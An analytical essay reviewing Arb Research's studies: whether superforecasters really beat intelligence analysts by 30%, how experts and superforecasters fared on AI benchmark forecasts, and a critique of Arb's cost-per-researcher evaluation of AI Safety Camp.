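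### Where the 30% came from

People usually support the 30% claim with an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein's team compared Good Judgment's best pool with a prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions from 2013–14. The pool's average error was 34.7% lower than the market's (0.15 versus 0.23).

The two sides differed in their methods as well as their people, so Arb used the paper's other results to separate the two effects. When Good Judgment's forecasters traded on a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The forecasters therefore had a clear lead only with the sophisticated formula, which nobody had tried on the analysts' forecasts.

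The comparison had other problems. Goldstein's team picked the formula after seeing the results, although they replied that several other formulas came within 2% of it. The scoring also rewarded pool members for overstating the chance of events that could happen any day before a deadline, an incentive the market traders didn't have. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, added in the comments that analysts could choose questions outside their specialty. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble, and in that case the market was hardly a test of expertise.

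Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues on disease forecasting. The forecasters did about 3% better. Leech later checked Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* and found that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with doctorates, working outside their own area. Many people remember the book as showing that generalists match experts.

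For forecasts about AI, Arb suggested that funders might do better to look beyond generalists to machine learning professionals who are keen on forecasting. It argued that predicting how models improve with scale takes some understanding of how they work. Arb gave this view only a 40% chance of being right. The view runs against the interests of Yagudin, a professional generalist forecaster, which counts slightly in its favour.

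### The correction

Arb also made a mistake, writing that Goldstein's team had shown superforecasters outperforming the intelligence community. The day after publication, a commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning pool drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin first defended the wording by quoting a 2017 paper by Good Judgment's own researchers that described the result the same way. Oliver replied that the researchers were wrong too, and asked whether Arb had checked with Good Judgment.

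On 8 March 2022, Arb emailed Good Judgment and revised the post to credit the project's "best-performing aggregation method" instead. Six days later, Yagudin added that Good Judgment had confirmed Oliver's point that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a reply. They admitted that imprecise language on their website had added to the confusion, and said that no data directly compared superforecasters with the analysts' market. They also doubted that Goldstein's study was the source of the 30% figure. David Ignatius had reported that figure in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

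Their reply also contained evidence in the superforecasters' favor. In the tournament's fourth year the superforecasters had their own market, and Good Judgment found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the sophisticated pool. If that had also been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts using the same method, which would mean that who was forecasting affected accuracy. But the questions were different, and failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good.

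### Later results on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

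| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score would be about 0.84 and the other group's about 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

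Over all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have been more optimistic about their own fields rather than better informed. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

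An earlier contest gives Arb's suggestion somewhat better support. From 2021 to 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. Steinhardt, who also runs forecasting contests, is the sort of person Arb had in mind, and his forecasts were among the best calibrated. But the crowd on Metaculus, which anyone can join, did as well as he did.

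These results partly support Arb. Superforecasters had no general advantage over experts, and they did worse on AI. It is less clear whether they did worse because they lacked technical knowledge, and they may since have caught up. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported when each group expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups also predicted how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, so we will learn very little from the outcome about which group is better.

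## The evaluation of AI Safety Camp

To evaluate AI Safety Camp, Arb had to estimate what the participants would have done without the camp. Nobody can observe this, whereas in its forecasting studies Arb could check predictions against what happened.

The camp started in 2018 and runs about once a year. Newcomers form small teams and spend around three months on a research project, often alongside a degree or a job. It moved online with the fourth camp, when Covid struck. Each project now has a research lead who proposes it, chooses the team and does part of the work. Research leads don't have to be well known, so the camp can grow without competing for the field's few famous mentors.

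By late 2023 the organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, had almost no money. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, they explained that some past grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. They had frozen $255,000 in case they had to return it. Their operations coordinator left, and the two of them ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, from separate funding. Linsefors said that they had never had time to follow up participants properly and wanted to test their own beliefs about the camp. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, later suggested that they commissioned it because the camp was struggling to raise money, since better-funded programmes had little incentive to pay for an outside analysis. In early 2024 AI Safety Camp published an appeal for donations that quoted Arb's preliminary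 estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

### Why Arb counted researchers

The full report came out on 23 January 2024. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, began with a formula adapted from economists' models of growth:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Allocation is how well the field matches people to projects, scored from 0 to 1. Holton and Yagudin argued that effort, productivity and allocation all have upper limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. They also thought the camp was too short to have a lasting effect on effort, productivity or allocation. They therefore tried to count counterfactual researchers, meaning people who became AI safety researchers only because of the camp.

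The argument from upper limits is weak. When factors are multiplied, a 10% rise in any of them raises the total by 10%, and a limit only matters to a field that is close to it. The practical argument is better. Holton and Yagudin didn't think they could judge research quality, because it is often unclear how much a paper helps safety and how much it makes AI more capable, so they counted publications instead.

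This treats an exceptional researcher and a mediocre one as equal. One critic on LessWrong argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so an evaluator should add up what the alumni go on to produce. Linsefors thought this was reasonable but a lot more work. Among the people they tracked, Holton and Yagudin considered Fabien Roger, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, typical of the new researchers, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, the most impactful. These examples give some idea of quality, but a funder couldn't use them to compare the camp with another programme.

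### How Arb reached 5–10%

Arb sent a survey to participants from every camp and received 24 replies out of a total of 249 people. To avoid relying only on those who chose to answer, it also looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6. Those camps were all online, and enough time had passed for their participants to publish something.

Of the 101 people, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. Arb left out papers from the camp project and any follow-up work. It then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

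In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who didn't reply, the rate falls to 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin trusted the tracking data most and estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

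The 7.9% figure is the best of these, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because Arb's filter removed anyone with a background in machine learning, including people whom the camp may have turned towards safety, and because the method missed anyone who went into safety work without publishing. But applicants to the camp are already interested in AI safety, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, so some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. Arb had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell which error was larger.

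The range is also too narrow for the confidence Arb attached to it. With eight cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 4–15% and a 70% interval of about 5–11%. The 70% interval is almost the same as Arb's range, which left little room for the possibility that Arb had misjudged some of the eight careers or that later camps would differ.

Camps 4 to 6 averaged about 34 of the tracked participants each, while the ninth had 159 participants and two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Oliver Habryka had assessed a recent camp's plans for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to AI safety researchers. He thought the research leads were much worse than in earlier years, so he was unwilling to rely on the camp's track record, although Arb seemed to. This is one grantmaker's opinion, but if he is right, Arb's conversion rate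 may be too high for the camps that donors were being asked to fund.

### The cost of a new researcher

Arb took its costs from the organisers' proposed budgets. The cheap version, at $58,000, would pay two organisers for four months. The full version, at $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and spend $185,000 on stipends for research leads and team members. Arb rounded these totals to $60,000 and $300,000 and assumed 100 participants a year. The table also includes three conversion rates for which Arb did not work out a cost.

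| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost per researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per researcher at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Top of the 95% interval for 8 of 101 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | Top of Arb's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | Bottom of Arb's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 4% | Bottom of the 95% interval | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 1.6% | Survey, if no non-respondent was converted | $37,500 | $187,500 |

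Arb's estimates run from $6,000 to $60,000, but its summary gives only $12,000 to $30,000. The narrower range comes from pairing the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This would make sense if better-funded camps converted more people, but Arb gave no evidence that they do.

The report also gives the number of survey respondents who called the camp pivotal as four, and later as five. When comparing the camp with other ways to spend money, it uses a cost of about $40,000 per new researcher, which is above the summary's range, and doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

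For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's training grants cost an average of $53,000 for a year. They argued that the camp compared well even if every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise not have entered the field. Arb's evidence supports this much better for the cheap camp than for the full camp, which pays stipends. At $600 a place, the cheap camp beats $53,000 per new researcher if it converts 1.1% of participants, which is below the most pessimistic survey figure. At $3,000 a place, the full camp has to convert 5.7%, which is within Arb's range.

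The two sums also pay for different things, since a grant covers a year of full-time training that someone leaving the camp may still need. One alumnus wrote in the comments that the camp had led to two rounds of MATS and then to a grant for independent research. The camp, MATS and the grantmaker could each count this person as a success, but the full cost was far more than $30,000.

The estimates also leave out participants' time. If 100 people each worked 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, they would put in 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Much of that time goes into learning and research, so it isn't wasted, but the total is several times the hours the organisers work.

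Holton and Yagudin also compared the camp with paying an existing researcher for a year, at about $80,000. If a company or government later employs the new researcher, the original funder gets the later research free. If the same funder has to pay the salary, it must choose between new researchers and existing ones. Producing more researchers won't help if the field is short of money. Holton and Yagudin couldn't tell whether it was, although Holton guessed that adding researchers was the better use of funds. A year later the camp's organisers wrote in Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the bottlenecks had shifted to funding for salaries and to managing organisations, which by Arb's reasoning makes each new researcher less valuable.

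### Conversion or acceleration?

MATS pairs carefully selected newcomers with established researchers, full time. Commenting on the report, Kidd said that much of MATS's value came from helping people become competent sooner, and that many of them would have entered AI safety anyway. Kidd also objected to comparing an $80,000 salary with the $40,000 cost of producing a researcher, because a field needs both. Kidd thought the field mainly lacked mentors and people able to lead research, and that Arb was wrong to leave out the camp's role in developing them.

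Holton largely agreed, describing MATS as a next step for many camp participants. Holton said Arb had treated any effect it couldn't measure as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative, and that research leads would be a good subject for a follow-up. Linsefors agreed that the programmes were complementary but rejected the idea of a pipeline with the camp at an early stage. Participants arrive with very different levels of experience, and some come back, including a former research lead who returned as a team member. Kidd had said that people would otherwise apply for grants and move to a research hub, which Linsefors thought was right for MATS but wrong for the camp.

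Kidd's objection has some merit even for the camp, because twice as many survey respondents reported a nudge as a conversion. A nudge might save someone a year or no time at all. Arb didn't estimate how much time people saved, so its figures leave out the benefit that participants reported more often.

Another commenter pointed Holton to a model from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The model measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years, and Holton tried a quick version for the camp. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and did 10 years of research, $1 million would buy about 333 such years. Holton said this was similar to the Center's own estimate for one of its courses.

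The commenter replied that the Center's model discounts future research by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years of research today. The model also counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. Holton reduced the 10 years to about 4.5, assumed half the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the rest. This gave 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 years per $1 million. Holton added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the result again, to about 37. These adjustments, which used no new information about the camp, lowered the estimate by almost 90%.

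### Arb's ties to the camp

Both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. The organisers' list of alumni careers, which the report reproduces, includes "Arb (2 founders)". The report also names Leech, one of the directors, as a typical researcher produced by the camp, chosen from the survey respondents who had called it pivotal. At least one of those four or five replies therefore came from the company running the survey. Removing Leech from the four would lower the most pessimistic conversion rate from 1.6% to 1.2%. It would change the 5–10% estimate much less, because that estimate comes mainly from the tracking data.

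According to Ellen, Leech deliberately stood back and appointed Holton, who had no connection with the camp, as the main evaluator. But Yagudin is a co-author, and Arb invited both directors and both organisers to comment before publication. The original text disclosed that the organisers had commissioned the work, but Arb added the note about its directors' ties later.

On LessWrong, one reader argued that people very rarely strongly criticise whoever is paying them in public. Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. A reader answered that people feel indebted even after a single payment, and that Arb would have other clients to think about. Ellen called the concern valid and advised taking the report "with a grain of salt" and checking its premises.

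The report contains the material needed to criticise it, including the 1.6% rate and the $60,000 cost. Most of the choices that favour the camp are in the summary, which omits both figures. This could reflect an evaluator friendly to the camp, or an ordinary preference for middle estimates.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety training programmes and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. None had published a comparison group. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected, using admission scores that programmes already hold.

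This would address the main weakness in Arb's study, but one camp is too small for it. The ninth camp had 222 applications to join teams and about 130 team members, which leaves around 90 people to compare them with. If 8% of the members and 4% of the others became researchers, that would be about 10 people compared with 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thomas-Walters recommended pooling several programmes for this reason.

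### What happened next

Linsefors had said that Arb would publish a second report, based partly on interviews with the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, but it doesn't appear to have come out. Holton also said that Arb wanted to assess similar programmes, because comparing several would make each result more useful. Arb has apparently not published any other evaluation of a training programme, though it may have done some privately.

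The camp survived, raising $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, for its tenth edition. It is unclear how much Arb's estimate helped. When the organisers raised money again in 2025, one supporter on Manifund called the camp the most cost-effective way to turn money into AI safety talent, but said this was "largely based on vibes and not explicit calculation".

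Larger support came later that year. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, including $110,000 that depended on matching donations from others. This contradicts Thomas-Walters's statement that the camp had never held a grant from a major funder. Only one of the fund's three groups of evaluators recommended funding the camp. That group included the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing".

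AI Safety Camp scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000, and ideally $90,000, for the next one, and put the cost of a basic camp at up to $126,000. The organisers quoted Mowshowitz in that appeal but didn't mention Arb's estimate. In a version posted on the EA Forum, AI Safety Camp said that $50,000 of matching money was still unclaimed, down from $90,000 in January, so donors had probably given about $40,000 by then.
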